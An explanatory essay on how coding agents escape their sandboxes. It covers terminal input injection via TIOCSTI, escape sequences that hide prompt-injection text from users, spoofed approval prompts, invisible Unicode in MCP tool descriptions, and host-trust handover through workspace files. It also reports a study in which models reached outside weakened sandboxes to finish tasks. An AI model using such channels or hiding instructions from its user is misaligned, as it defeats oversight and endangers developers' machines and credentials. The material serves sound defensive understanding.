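# Terminals, editor extensions and clipboards as ways out of a coding agent's sandbox

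## How a coding agent is connected to the machine it runs on

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read and edit files and run commands in a software project. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity, and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. All of them can run on a developer's laptop, which also holds passwords, access keys and the developer's other work. Vendors therefore offer a sandbox for at least part of the agent's work. In a sandbox, the operating system limits what a process can read, write and connect to. The host is the developer's machine and everything on it that runs outside the sandbox.

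The other reason to use a sandbox is convenience. Without one, the agent program has to ask the user before almost every command, and people who approve commands all day stop reading them. *Beyond permission prompts*, the Anthropic engineering post that introduced Claude Code's sandbox, reports 84% fewer of these questions in the company's internal use.

A sandbox can never fully isolate a coding agent, because the agent has to change real project files and show its results to a person. Some of the connections that make this possible allow more than their designers intended. An escape channel is any connection through which a sandboxed process can cause an effect that the sandbox should have prevented. Terminals, editors, clipboards and background services have all served as escape channels.

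### One request on one laptop

Suppose a developer opens a terminal window, starts Claude Code in a project folder and types "run the tests and fix the failure". The terminal is an ordinary desktop program on the host. Keystrokes travel from it to Claude Code, and text travels back, through a pseudo-terminal, which is the kernel object that links a terminal window to the programs running in it. (The kernel is the core of the operating system, the part that controls access to files, devices and the network.)

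Claude Code, the agent program, runs as a process on the laptop with the developer's own access rights. The model runs on the servers of Anthropic or another provider. Claude Code sends the model the request and, later, the contents of any file the agent reads. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* points out that a sandbox does not change this traffic. A secret in a file the agent reads therefore leaves the laptop with or without a sandbox.

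The model's reply contains a request to use a tool, in this case a shell command that runs the tests. Claude Code starts a shell, the shell starts the test runner, and the test runner starts whatever the tests need, perhaps a compiler and a few helper scripts. When the sandbox is on, all these processes run inside it. Each process inherits the limits of the one that started it, so a helper script has no more access than the shell had. Codex works the same way. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, tools such as git, package managers and test runners inherit the limits when Codex runs them.

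One test fails, and the agent program forwards the error message to the model. The model outputs a request to read a source file and then a request to change a line in it. Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files are part of the agent program, so they handle these requests without a shell. They run outside the sandbox, under permission rules that Claude Code checks.

The developer also has the project open in a code editor. The editor detects the changed file and reloads it. Its language server, a background program that provides completions and error messages, analyses the code again. An extension may look for the project's Python interpreter, and the editor's Git support may scan the repository. All of this happens on the host with the developer's full permissions and without any action by the developer.

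A second test fails because it needs a database, which the developer runs in a container. The database server and the service that manages containers are both daemons, background services that do work for other programs, sometimes with more privileges than those programs have. Both run outside the sandbox. By default, Claude Code's sandbox stops commands from connecting directly to servers on the host, so the test keeps failing until someone loosens the sandbox's limits or runs the test elsewhere. How much access looser limits give depends on the daemon. Anthropic warns in its sandbox documentation that access to the Docker socket, the connection point of a popular container service, amounts to access to the host.

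### What the operating system restricts

Vendors rarely write the enforcement themselves. Claude Code and Codex both rely on Seatbelt on macOS and on a program named bubblewrap on Linux.

Seatbelt attaches a profile to a process. The profile lists rules for operations such as reading or writing files under a certain path, opening a network connection, or contacting a system service. The kernel checks each operation against these rules and returns an error if it is forbidden. Claude Code's profile also blocks Apple Events, which are messages that one macOS application can use to control another. The receiving application acts with its own permissions, so a sandboxed command could otherwise use an Apple Event to launch a program outside the sandbox. Users can lift the block, but Anthropic warns that doing so removes the isolation of code execution entirely.

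A sandbox profile's security depends heavily on whether it allows or denies operations that no rule mentions. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), a research series from the company Pillar Security, traced one escape from Antigravity to a Seatbelt profile that allowed everything it did not expressly forbid. The writer of such a profile has to think of every dangerous feature in macOS. If a profile denies by default, an omission breaks a legitimate tool instead of leaving a dangerous feature open.

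Bubblewrap changes what a process can see by using namespaces, a Linux feature that gives a group of processes a private version of something that programs normally share. In the file system that bubblewrap sets up, the agent can write to the workspace, which is its project folder, but the rest of the disk is read-only or missing. Bubblewrap also gives the command a network namespace with no connection to the outside. Some Linux distributions restrict ordinary users from creating namespaces. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, for example, the default security policy stops bubblewrap from working until an administrator adds an exception.

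A command with no network access could not download a package, so Claude Code runs a proxy on the host and lets the command connect only to that proxy. The proxy checks each requested server's name against a list of allowed domains, which starts empty. By default, it does not inspect the contents of encrypted traffic. Programs that ignore the proxy and try to connect directly, as most database drivers do, cannot reach the network.

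Landlock, added to Linux in 2021, lets a process restrict its own access to files. From then on, the process and everything it starts can touch only the folders on a list, and none of them can regain the lost rights. The file system looks the same, but forbidden operations fail. Landlock requires neither administrator rights nor namespaces, so it can work where a distribution's policy blocks bubblewrap. Later versions of Linux added Landlock rules for network ports.

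Seccomp filters system calls, the requests that a program makes to the kernel. It can block a type of call, or calls with particular numbers in them, but it cannot check a file path, because the path sits in memory that the filter cannot read. It therefore works well for blocking a whole kind of action but poorly for restricting which folders a program may open. On Linux, Claude Code uses seccomp to block Unix sockets, the connection points, usually files, through which programs on one machine communicate, because a network namespace does not block sockets that exist as files. Installing the filter is optional, but it matters when Claude Code runs on Windows in WSL2, Microsoft's Linux environment. WSL2 uses a Unix socket to have the Windows host launch Windows programs, and according to Anthropic only the filter can block that socket.

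All four mechanisms enforce whatever policy they are given, and the default policies are looser than the word "sandbox" suggests. Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. It then lets commands write to the workspace and a temporary folder. Commands can also read almost the entire disk, including files that hold credentials, unless the user lists those files as off-limits. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox, although a setting can make it refuse to start instead. It has no sandbox on native Windows. OpenAI's Codex applies its sandbox automatically in the default permission mode, and the sandbox has a Windows version.

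The broad right to read is tolerable only because network access is limited. A process that can read an access key but can reach only approved servers has trouble sending the key anywhere. Anthropic also notes that a process without network access that can write anywhere could tamper with a program that has network access. Relaxing the limits on either files or the network therefore weakens the protection the other provides.

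### A sandbox around commands, or around the agent

Claude Code's built-in sandbox is a per-command sandbox: it surrounds the shell commands that the agent runs but leaves out the agent program. Anthropic publishes a list of what this leaves outside:

- the built-in tools that read, edit and write files, search the web and fetch web pages
- hooks, which are commands that the user sets Claude Code to run at certain moments, such as after every edit
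- local MCP servers, programs that offer the model extra tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect a model to outside tools
- language servers that Claude Code starts for itself, separate from the editor's
- plugin monitors and small helper commands, such as the one that fills the status line

The built-in tools follow Claude Code's permission rules. The other programs on the list run with the user's full access.

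A sandbox rule that denies reading a folder does not stop Claude Code's Read tool from opening a file there. The sandbox's list of allowed domains also does not limit the tool that fetches web pages. The University of Vermont warns in its guidance on Claude Code that the built-in tools and the shell can reach the same files, and that a control on one does not automatically cover the other.

There is a case for leaving the built-in tools outside the sandbox. Anthropic explains that they run inside the Claude Code process and do not start arbitrary programs, so a check on the path or web domain can govern them. A shell command can start any program, and its text may reveal little about what it will do. This reasoning does not extend to hooks and MCP servers, which are separate programs, often from other people, and can contain any code. Claude Code protects them indirectly, by having the sandbox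 deny writes to the files that define hooks, MCP servers and permissions, even inside the workspace. A sandboxed command therefore cannot register a new hook and wait for Claude Code to run it on the host.

The sandbox can instead enclose the agent program itself. Anthropic publishes a tool, the sandbox runtime, that applies the same Seatbelt or bubblewrap limits to the whole Claude Code process and everything it starts. A container or a virtual machine can also hold the agent program, and a virtual machine adds its own kernel.

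| Program | Per-command sandbox | Sandbox runtime around the agent program |
|---|---|---|
| Model | On a remote server | On a remote server |
| Shell, test runner and their child processes | Inside | Inside |
| Agent program and its file tools | Outside | Inside |
| Hooks, local MCP servers and language servers that the agent program starts | Outside | Inside |
| Terminal window | Outside | Outside |
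| Editor, its extensions and its language servers | Outside | Outside |
| Daemons that were already running | Outside | Outside |

A sandbox around the whole agent program must let it contact the model's provider and update Claude Code's own settings, which sandboxed shell commands don't need to do. Anthropic warns that a session with write access to those settings could leave behind a hook or an MCP server that runs without a sandbox the next time the developer starts Claude Code, and it advises extra rules to prevent that. Anthropic still considers the per-command sandbox insufficient on its own for fully unattended work.

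The last three rows of the table are the same in both columns because the developer started the terminal, the editor and the daemons independently of the agent. A boundary around the agent program does not apply to them, however strict it is, but they still share the workspace with the agent.

### From what the agent writes to what the host runs

One way to think about that shared folder is to divide the coding agent's boundary into three layers, as Cohen and colleagues do. Direct execution covers what the agent process can run, workspace writes cover the files it can create or change, and host trust covers what programs outside the sandbox later do with those files.

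In the example, the test run is direct execution, and the operating system controls it closely. The corrected source file is a workspace write, which the policy permits because fixing the file was the task. Host trust begins when the editor picks up the change. If the changed file is plain source code, the editor displays it and little else happens. But a project folder also contains files that control what other programs do. Editors load task definitions from it, Python extensions search it for interpreters to run, and Git reads settings there that can name helper programs. A process that is allowed to write to such a file can determine what an unsandboxed program does next without breaking a sandbox rule.

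The series covers seven findings in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. The researchers report that in almost every case the agent did not have to break the sandbox directly, because it wrote something that a trusted program outside later ran, loaded or accepted as safe. Pillar Security sells a product that watches for this handover, so it has a commercial interest in the third layer. The vendors' responses are better evidence than Pillar's framing. Five of the seven entries record a fix. Google accepted the two Antigravity reports as valid vulnerabilities but lowered their severity because it judged them difficult to exploit. For one, it noted that an attacker would need to deceive the user or get the user to trust a repository containing hostile text.

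The scheme fits files best. But a test runner also prints text to a terminal, and a program may put text on the clipboard or send a message to a daemon, and none of these actions has to leave a file in the workspace. Cohen and colleagues count Docker's socket among the host-side features that a sandboxed agent can influence, so they evidently mean host trust to include more than files. On this broader reading, the third layer includes every program on the host that acts on something a sandboxed process produced.

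### Why an agent would cross the boundary

An agent may cross the sandbox boundary because somebody else has steered it through prompt injection, which is text that the agent reads and the model treats as an instruction. Coding agents read much that their users did not write, including documentation, bug reports, code comments, third-party packages, logs and web pages. Even the error message from a failed test can contain text from a third-party package. An attacker who gets an instruction into any of this material can use the agent's access to the laptop without having their own.

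Anthropic introduced its sandbox largely to counter this threat, but *Beyond permission prompts* overstates the protection when it says that "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated". Anthropic's documentation now describes the sandbox as "not a complete isolation boundary", and the Pillar findings show how an injected instruction could take effect on the host through files the agent was allowed to write.

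An agent may also cross the boundary with no attacker involved, to finish its task. In the example, the user asked for passing tests, but one cannot pass because the sandbox makes the database unreachable, so the agent could finish the job by getting around the sandbox. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) studied this behaviour by giving Claude models routine tasks in intentionally weakened sandboxes, with something helpful placed outside. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, though they then behaved in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models did. These rates do not show how often an agent leaves its sandbox in everyday work, because the designers of such tests deliberately include the temptation.

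The two causes call for different model-level remedies. Screening web pages for hostile instructions does not help when an agent reaches outside its sandbox because a database is blocked. O'Rahilly and Kaviani made models reach outside less often with measures that included describing the sandbox and its rules to them, but an attacker's text can contradict that description. The operating system's limits apply equally in both cases, because the kernel checks the operation regardless of the motive.

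## Terminal input: programs that can type into the user's shell

For most of its history, Linux has let a process use a kernel feature called TIOCSTI to insert characters into the input of the terminal it shares with the user. A shell outside the sandbox may then read those characters as if the user had typed them. Programmers have known for decades that TIOCSTI is dangerous, but the official Linux kernel had no setting to disable it until 2023.

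### How typed text reaches a program

A pseudo-terminal connects the terminal window at one end to the shell and the programs it starts at the other. When the developer presses a key, the window writes a character to its end, and the kernel keeps the character in an input queue until a program at the other end reads it. Claude Code reads the developer's typing while it runs in the foreground, and the shell reads it after Claude Code exits. The kernel does not record where a queued character came from, and if one program leaves a character unread, the next program can normally read it.

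Linux also groups processes into sessions. The shell in a terminal window, the agent program it started, and the test runner the agent program started usually all belong to one session. A session can have one controlling terminal, which the kernel uses to direct keyboard signals. Ctrl-C interrupts whatever is in the foreground of the session, and Ctrl-Z suspends it and brings back the shell. A new process inherits the session and controlling terminal of the process that started it.

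Programs control terminals and other devices through numbered kernel requests called ioctls. One of these, TIOCSTI, lets a process simulate terminal input by pushing characters into the input queue, according to Oracle's *TIOCSTI Hardening Option*. An ordinary process may do this only to its own controlling terminal. To type into any other terminal, it needs CAP_SYS_ADMIN, a broad administrative privilege. Matt Brown justified this rule in *make TIOCSTI ioctl require CAP_SYS_ADMIN* (2017) on the grounds that two different terminals indicate a security boundary, which only a privileged process should be able to cross.

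A sandbox is meant to separate the test runner from the developer's unsandboxed shell, but the two can share one controlling terminal, and the kernel's rule does not separate processes that do. Limits on files do not help, because the sandboxed process can type into the terminal without opening a forbidden file. The shell runs the typed text as a command with the developer's full permissions, perhaps after the sandboxed program has already exited.

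### Four CVEs for one kernel feature

CVE-2016-2781 is a vulnerability in chroot, a GNU coreutils command that can run a program as a different user and limit it to part of the disk. According to the security company Mondoo's vulnerability database, a program that chroot started as another user could escape to the parent session by pushing characters into the terminal's input buffer.

Bubblewrap had the same problem long before Claude Code or Codex existed. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2017-5226 Detail* describes how a program inside the sandbox could escape to the parent session through TIOCSTI. *CVE-2017-5226* (2017), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists versions up to 0.1.5 as vulnerable and gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0.

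The developers of Flatpak, a system for packaging and sandboxing Linux applications, responded to the bubblewrap flaw by adding a seccomp filter that refused TIOCSTI. Snap, a packaging system from Ubuntu's publisher, Canonical, had a similar filter. In March 2019, both filters turned out to have the same flaw. On 64-bit machines, they compared the whole 64-bit request number with the number for TIOCSTI, but the kernel uses only the lower 32 bits. If a request differed from TIOCSTI only in the upper 32 bits, the filter allowed it and the kernel carried it out as TIOCSTI.

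Ubuntu's *USN-3917-1* (2019) credits Jann Horn with discovering the snap flaw, which Canonical fixed in version 2.37.4 of snapd, the program that manages snaps. Ubuntu's *CVE-2019-10063* (2019) lists Flatpak 1.0.8, 1.2.4 and 1.3.1 as the fixed versions. In a note in Ubuntu's *CVE-2019-7303* (2019), the security team attributes the flaw partly to the kernel. The team acknowledges that the seccomp manual documents the limitation, but writes that the kernel should arguably run the filter on the value it will process. The kernel and the standard C library also used different types for the request number, which added to the problem.

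The Flatpak and snap developers knew about TIOCSTI and tried to block it, but their filters still left gaps. This makes the two cases more telling than the chroot and bubblewrap flaws, which could be seen as oversights.

The severity scores are less informative. They range from 4.6 for the chroot flaw to 7.5 for snap, 9.0 for Flatpak and 10.0 for bubblewrap, although all four flaws let a confined program type into somebody else's shell. Much of the spread comes from different assumptions about the attacker. The chroot flaw was scored as an attack by someone who already has an account on the machine and needs a user to take some action, while the snap flaw was scored as a network attack that requires neither. Ubuntu gave both the Flatpak and snap flaws only medium priority.

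### A dispute over where the bug is

In *TIOCSTI is a kernel problem* (2023), Jonathan de Boyne Pollard lists five earlier CVEs, from 2013 to 2017, and argues that such reports keep coming because people blame tools such as su and sudo, which run a command as another user, when the faulty code is in the kernel. Unix programmers were discussing the danger on Usenet around 1990, and some Unix systems restricted TIOCSTI or never had it. Linus Torvalds nevertheless added it to Linux in December 1993.

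De Boyne Pollard knows of only three uses for it. Two were in the old line editors of the C shell and the BSD Mail program, and modern line editors work without it. The third is in BRLTTY, which connects Braille devices to the Linux console.

In 2017, Brown proposed a Linux kernel option, off by default, that would require CAP_SYS_ADMIN for every use of TIOCSTI. The patch copied a protection from grsecurity, a set of security changes maintained outside the official kernel. James Morris called the patch "an ugly hack to an ugly feature" and suggested putting the check in a Linux security module, an optional component that adds access rules to the kernel.

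Alan Cox objected to the whole approach. On the kernel's security mailing list, Cox (2017) argued that the mistake is running a less trusted program on the user's own terminal, because TIOCSTI is only one of hundreds of things the program can then do to the user. He said the correct solution was to give the program its own pseudo-terminal. Two weeks later, he added that a new privilege for TIOCSTI would not help, since an attacker could use the other terminal interfaces. He argued that applications would need changing anyway, so their developers might as well fix the real problem.

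Brown's patch and others like it failed, but other systems restricted or disabled the feature. *TIOCSTI hardening*, a page in isopenbsdsecu.re's review of OpenBSD's security measures, reports that Android has allowed only a fixed list of terminal requests since June 2015, and that Theo de Raadt disabled TIOCSTI in OpenBSD on 28 June 2017.

Kees Cook succeeded in Linux five years later, with a patch of a few dozen lines. Cook's *tty: Allow TIOCSTI to be disabled* (2022) calls a security module for arbitrary terminal requests "hugely over-engineered", arguing that attackers were abusing only TIOCSTI. The patch adds a kernel build option and a setting, dev.tty.legacy_tiocsti, that an administrator can change while the machine is running. It went into Linux 6.2, released in February 2023.

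Cox described a secure design better than Cook did, but the CVEs support Cook's case for acting in the kernel anyway. Separate pseudo-terminals had been available to programmers for decades, yet one project after another had not used them.

### Braille keyboards and the default setting

Cook left TIOCSTI on by default. The option's help text described it as a dangerous legacy operation with "no meaningful real-world utility any more", so Geert Uytterhoeven, another kernel developer, replied that Cook should either change the default or make the text less alarming. Samuel Thibault disputed that TIOCSTI had no use, because BRLTTY relied on it to pass on what people typed on Braille devices. He warned in the discussion of Cook's patch (2022) that security-minded distributions would switch the feature off whatever the default was.

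Debian disabled TIOCSTI, and by June 2023 Thibault was reporting that blind users who rebooted into a Linux 6.3 kernel found their keyboards no longer worked at all. They were advising each other to turn TIOCSTI back on system-wide. Some people wanted the BRLTTY package to do this automatically, which would have removed the protection for every Ubuntu user, because Ubuntu installs that package by default.

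One developer suggested rewriting BRLTTY to use a pseudo-terminal. Thibault answered that another screen reader already worked that way and could not make the login prompt accessible. (De Boyne Pollard maintains that BRLTTY could have adopted a design without TIOCSTI that had been public since 2014.) Cook instead proposed an exception for privileged programs, and Thibault's *TIOCSTI: always enable for CAP_SYS_ADMIN* (2023) added it. Since Linux 6.4.8, a process with CAP_SYS_ADMIN can use TIOCSTI even when the setting is off. BRLTTY normally runs with that privilege, but a sandboxed command with an ordinary developer's rights does not.

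Arch Linux disabled TIOCSTI when it moved to Linux 6.2, and the Fenrir screen reader stopped working properly. In an Arch bug report, Storm (2023) asked Arch to use the kernel's default, which leaves it enabled. An Arch developer refused, saying that people who needed TIOCSTI should enable it case by case. However, the setting for enabling it on a running system did not work until kernel 6.2.6.

In December 2023, Cascardo (2023) of Canonical proposed that Ubuntu's development kernel also disable TIOCSTI. Two months later, sping (2024), a reader of the Linux news site LWN, pointed out that Debian's stable release, bookworm, still allowed it. This is consistent with Thibault's account, because bookworm shipped with Linux 6.1, which had no option to disable it.

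In June 2025, Saxena told kernel developers in *Possible TTY privilege escalation in TIOCSTI ioctl* (2025) that most distributions still enabled TIOCSTI by default. The record for Arch, Debian and Ubuntu makes that doubtful for recent desktop systems, and Saxena's own message describes Ubuntu 24.04 as restricting it. But Oracle still tells Oracle Linux administrators to turn it off themselves. Developers have to check the setting on a particular laptop to know whether it is enabled there.

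Saxena's main concern was the exception for privileged programs. The kernel checks the privileges of the process that makes the request, not those of the process that opened the terminal. An unprivileged process might therefore hand an open terminal to a privileged one, which could then mistakenly use TIOCSTI on its behalf. Cook had asked Thibault in 2023 to check the opener's privileges, but Thibault kept the simpler test because BRLTTY reopens consoles whenever the user switches between them.

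Theodore Ts'o (2025) doubted that this was a serious problem. Using TIOCSTI when it is off, or turning it back on, requires administrative privileges, so Ts'o asked what privilege an attacker would gain. Ts'o suggested a security module for administrators who wanted a stricter ban. That answer is fairly reassuring for an agent's sandbox, but it holds only where TIOCSTI is off and the sandboxed process lacks administrative rights.

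### A second route on the text console

Less than a month after the release of Linux 6.2, Jakub Wilk (2023) told the oss-security mailing list that another request, TIOCLINUX, could have much the same effect. The program gpm uses it to copy and paste with a mouse on Linux's text consoles, the full-screen terminals that the kernel draws when no desktop is running. Pasting puts text into the console's input. Cox had therefore been right that other terminal interfaces could take TIOCSTI's place, though Cook may also have been right that attackers were abusing only TIOCSTI.

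This route is much narrower because it does not work in a desktop terminal window or over SSH, the usual way to log in to a remote machine. Most developers would run a coding agent in one of those two places. Hanno Böck (2023) therefore rated it a much smaller risk than TIOCSTI, but still wrote a patch to let administrators switch it off.

In April, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains this part of the kernel, objected that a version requiring CAP_SYS_ADMIN would break ordinary programs that used the request without that privilege, and would change nothing for programs like gpm that already ran as root. That August, Günther Noack, who works on Landlock, asked for the change to be reconsidered, in an exchange that Lukashev (2023) quotes on the kernel-hardening mailing list. Noack's example was ping, which tests whether another computer responds. A version of ping that used Landlock to give up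 its file access would still have access to the terminal it prints to. An attacker who took control of it on a text console could use TIOCLINUX to control the unsandboxed shell it was started from. Kroah-Hartman was willing to look again at a properly submitted patch if somebody had tested that it wouldn't break anything.

### What each defence costs the user

Switching TIOCSTI off in the kernel protects every program on the machine, including tools whose developers have never heard of TIOCSTI. It doesn't affect interactive use unless the user depends on software such as Fenrir. But the vendor of a coding agent has to leave that decision to the distribution or the administrator. Some users also have kernels older than 6.2, which lack the setting, and the setting does not cover TIOCLINUX.

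A sandbox can instead start the program in a new session. The new session has no controlling terminal, so the kernel's existing rule refuses TIOCSTI to any process in it that lacks CAP_SYS_ADMIN. The program can still read from and print to the terminal through the file descriptors it inherited. But Ctrl-C no longer reaches it directly, the shell cannot suspend and resume it in the usual way, and the kernel doesn't notify it when the window changes size. Programs that ask for a password by opening their controlling terminal can't do so, because they no longer have one.

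How much this matters depends on what the sandbox surrounds. Most shell commands that an agent runs need no typing from the user, so a per-command sandbox can put each one in a new session with little disruption, as long as the agent program can stop the command by other means. Using a new session is harder when the sandbox surrounds the whole agent program, because the user types into the agent and expects Ctrl-C to work.

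The documentation of ai-jail, an open-source wrapper that runs whole agents such as Claude Code and Codex inside bubblewrap on Linux, reflects this difference. Bubblewrap starts a new session only if the calling tool requests one. ai-jail requests one in non-interactive runs and always in its lockdown mode, which is meant for hostile workloads and also makes the project read-only and cuts off the network. It does not request one in ordinary interactive runs. The documentation gives no reason, but the loss of keyboard control would be an obvious one.

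The remaining defence, which Cox recommended, is to give the sandboxed program its own pseudo-terminal. The program keeps full keyboard control because the pseudo-terminal is its controlling terminal. If it uses TIOCSTI, the characters go into the pseudo-terminal's input queue, which the user's shell never reads. Other terminal requests also act on the pseudo-terminal, so the sandbox developer does not have to predict which one an attacker will try.

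Using a separate pseudo-terminal means writing a relay that runs outside the sandbox. The relay must copy every keystroke in and all output back, pass on signals and changes of window size, and detect when the program inside suspends itself. De Boyne Pollard remarks that adding all this to a tool like sudo would take it much of the way to becoming screen, a program that manages whole terminal sessions. Noack agreed that a separate pseudo-terminal was the correct solution on Linux but thought it impractical for a utility as small as ping, which would have to start a second process just to copy data back and forth. This objection is weaker for a coding agent, which is already a large interactive program.

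A relay can make the terminal work less well for the user. ai-jail includes such a relay, although its documentation presents it as a way to keep a status bar on the screen, not as a security measure. ai-jail turns the relay off by default when the user already works in tmux or Zellij, which divide one terminal window into several. According to the documentation, the nested pseudo-terminals otherwise cause flicker during resizing, lose some keyboard information and interfere with Secure Input, a protection for typed passwords. For Codex, the relay also has to send an extra keystroke after each resize to make the screen redraw at the new width. A relay that only copies output back does not stop escape sequences (control characters that a terminal obeys instead of displaying) from reaching the user's real terminal window.

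## Terminal output: what the user sees and what the model reads

A sandbox normally lets a program print anything, because the developer needs to see its output. Escape sequences in that output can recolour text, overwrite it, or make the terminal program itself do something on the host. The model receives the output as a string of characters rather than as the displayed screen, so the user and the model can read different things.

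### Text and instructions in one stream

Early terminals were separate machines, each with a screen and a keyboard, connected to a computer by a cable. The cable carried a single stream of characters from the computer, so instructions to move the cursor or clear the screen had to travel in the same stream as the text. Engineers call this in-band signalling. By the standard convention, a non-printing character called escape marks the next few characters as an instruction. A modern terminal window is a program that imitates such a machine, and a pseudo-terminal still carries one stream in each direction.

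The stream does not record where each part of it came from. If Claude Code prints a test runner's error message, and part of that message came from a third-party package, the terminal acts on an escape sequence from the package just as it would on one from Claude Code.

| Effect | Ordinary use | What happens to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and style | Red for failed tests, green for passed ones | Text in the background colour becomes invisible |
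| Cursor movement | Progress bars, full-screen programs | New text replaces text already on the screen |
| Erasing | Redrawing the screen | Earlier output disappears |
| Links | Clickable file names and web addresses | The visible label can differ from the address |
| Requests to the terminal | Changing the window title, asking where the cursor is | Usually nothing, because the effect is elsewhere |

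Requests to the terminal are the most directly relevant to a sandbox, because the terminal program runs on the host and carries them out with its own access, no matter which process printed them. Terminals differ in which requests they accept.

### How the two versions come apart

Suppose the test runner in the earlier example draws a progress bar. It prints a short bar, moves the cursor back, and prints a slightly longer bar over it. The developer sees one bar filling up, but an agent program that records the output saves every version of the bar in order, separated by control characters, and may send all of them to the model.

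Overwritten text from a progress bar only wastes space, but if the overwritten text is a sentence, the model reads something the developer doesn't see. White text on a white background has the same result, because the model can read it as easily as any other text.

An attacker can therefore hide an injected instruction from the user without hiding it from the model. Prompt injection can work without concealment, but an attentive user who sees the instruction has a chance to stop the agent. Sandboxing the whole agent program doesn't prevent this concealment, because the terminal window stays outside the sandbox.

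The underlying mistake, which is older than coding agents, is passing text to another component without neutralising the characters that the component treats as control instructions. MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses lists it under the alternative name "ANSI injection".

### Escape sequences written by a model

In 2024, the researcher Leon Derczynski described how language models themselves can output escape sequences. *Terminal DiLLMa*, a post on Johann Rehberger's security blog Embrace The Red, built on this a week later. An agent program therefore had to distrust the model's replies as well as the output of other programs.

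Rehberger wrote a small command-line program that sent a document to OpenAI's GPT-4o and printed the reply without filtering it. When the document contained hostile instructions, the reply contained escape sequences that made the terminal beep, change colours, move the cursor and clear the screen. The model sometimes needed several attempts to produce the right characters. Letting a model run code made this more reliable. Late in the testing, Rehberger discovered that models can also read control characters and repeat them, which improved reliability too.

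Other effects went beyond the display. In the terminal built into the VS Code editor, the reply contained a clickable link with data from the conversation in its address, but VS Code asked for confirmation before opening it. Apple's Terminal had a more serious weakness, which David Leadbeater had presented at the DEF CON security conference the year before. Without any click, an escape sequence could make Terminal look up a domain name that contained data from the conversation. This still worked when Rehberger tried it. He also got some terminals to write text to the clipboard.

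The demonstration program was Rehberger's own and ran without a sandbox, so the tests show that terminals act on escape sequences from a model, but not that any coding agent on the market was passing them on. The post mentions no fix for the weakness in Apple's Terminal. Rehberger considered escape sequences in general to be a terminal feature and wanted application developers to make model output safe before printing it. Rehberger's paper *Trust No AI* (2024) repeats that advice. Telling users that AI makes mistakes does little against text they cannot see, but the paper notes that vendors had mostly settled for doing so.

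### Hidden text from an MCP server

The security company Trail of Bits tested the commercial agent Claude Code 0.2.76 in April 2025. The company's *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* reports that the agent did not filter escape sequences in the descriptions or output of MCP tools.

In the main demonstration, a tool returned a few sentences about the user's computers. One sentence, in white text, directed Windows users to download Python packages from a particular server. The user saw only the harmless sentences around it. Claude also read the white text and recommended that server when the user asked a related question. An attacker who ran the server could have supplied malicious packages.

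White text disappears only on a white background, so this would fail on the dark terminals that many developers use. Hiding text by moving the cursor or erasing does not depend on the colour scheme. Trail of Bits describes overwriting an instruction with a false report of a clean security scan, and clearing the screen to remove a longer passage. The post also describes links that show one address but open another.

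Hidden text in a tool's description is harder for the user to guard against than hidden text in its output. The model receives the descriptions as soon as the agent program connects to the server, before it has used any tool. The hostile text therefore reaches the model even if the user checks every tool call. Trail of Bits calls this attack "line jumping".

Trail of Bits reported no fix, and it is unclear whether Anthropic has fixed this exact problem. Anthropic has since fixed related problems elsewhere in the program. According to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), version 2.1.113, released in April 2026, began showing the full text of multi-line commands that start with a comment, "closing a UI-spoofing vector".

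In October, Anthropic (2026) announced three more changes of this kind. A built-in GitHub command for cloud sessions no longer sends control characters from file names and error messages to the terminal. Skills, which are packaged instructions for the agent, can no longer run a shell command that contains raw control characters other than tabs and line breaks. Claude Code also no longer offers skills whose names contain hidden characters. None of these changes applies to the descriptions or output of MCP tools.

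### An altered approval prompt

A flaw in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, affected more sensitive text, the prompt where the user approves or rejects an action. OSV's *GHSA-4hmj-39m8-jwc7* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes how tool titles could carry escape sequences into approval prompts and permission logs. An untrusted tool could therefore alter both the text the user relied on to make a decision and the record of that decision.

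The flaw, CVE-2026-35651, affected versions 2026.2.13 to 2026.3.24. OpenClaw's developers fixed it by cleaning tool titles where they enter the program and extending an existing filter to the whole family of sequences that controls colour, cursor movement and erasing. Before the fix, they had anticipated the danger but blocked only part of it, as with the Flatpak and snap filters for TIOCSTI. The advisory's text gives 2026.3.25 as the fixed version, but its list of affected packages gives 2026.3.28, so the later version is the safer minimum.

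OSV lists the severity as medium, with scores of 4.3 and 5.3 under two versions of a scoring system. Both scores are based on a limited effect on the accuracy of information and no loss of secrets. That fairly describes a falsified prompt, but a misled user could approve something that does much more harm.

An approval prompt can also mislead the user without any escape sequence. According to GitLab's *GHSA-xww8-gqvh-92x9* (2026), OpenClaw could show a shortened version of a very long command in the prompt and then run the full command.

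### Invisible characters in tool descriptions

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, has a block of TAG characters that mirror the basic English letters, digits and punctuation. Unicode's designers meant them for labelling the language of a text but later abandoned that use. Most programs display nothing for them, so a sentence written in them can be hidden in a chat window or an editor as well as in a terminal.

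*Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, 2026) examines what this means for MCP. An MCP client, such as a coding agent, typically shows a tool's description to the user once, for approval, and then gives it to the model on every turn. The protocol doesn't require the text shown to the user to match the text given to the model.

Rashidi connected a real MCP client to a purpose-built malicious server and tried eight techniques. Three put hostile text in a tool's description, and two put it in the definition of the tool's inputs. The others used the tool's name, an error message, and a description that changed after the user had approved it. Rashidi recorded four outcomes for each technique:

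- All eight delivered the attacker's content into the material that a client would pass to the model.
- Four got past a simple filter, which flagged text only if it contained both a commanding phrase and a sensitive term such as "password".
- One, the description written in TAG characters, was absent from the approval view.
- In no case did the protocol force the client to ask for approval again.

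The filter flagged none of 25 harmless tool descriptions, so it was not simply rejecting everything.

The third result is weaker than it looks because no person reviewed anything. Rashidi simulated human review by deleting invisible characters and checking whether the hostile text was still there. This test was bound to find that TAG characters disappear. Rashidi did not test any product on the market, so the result does not show whether a particular product's approval window displays nothing, a blank box or a warning.

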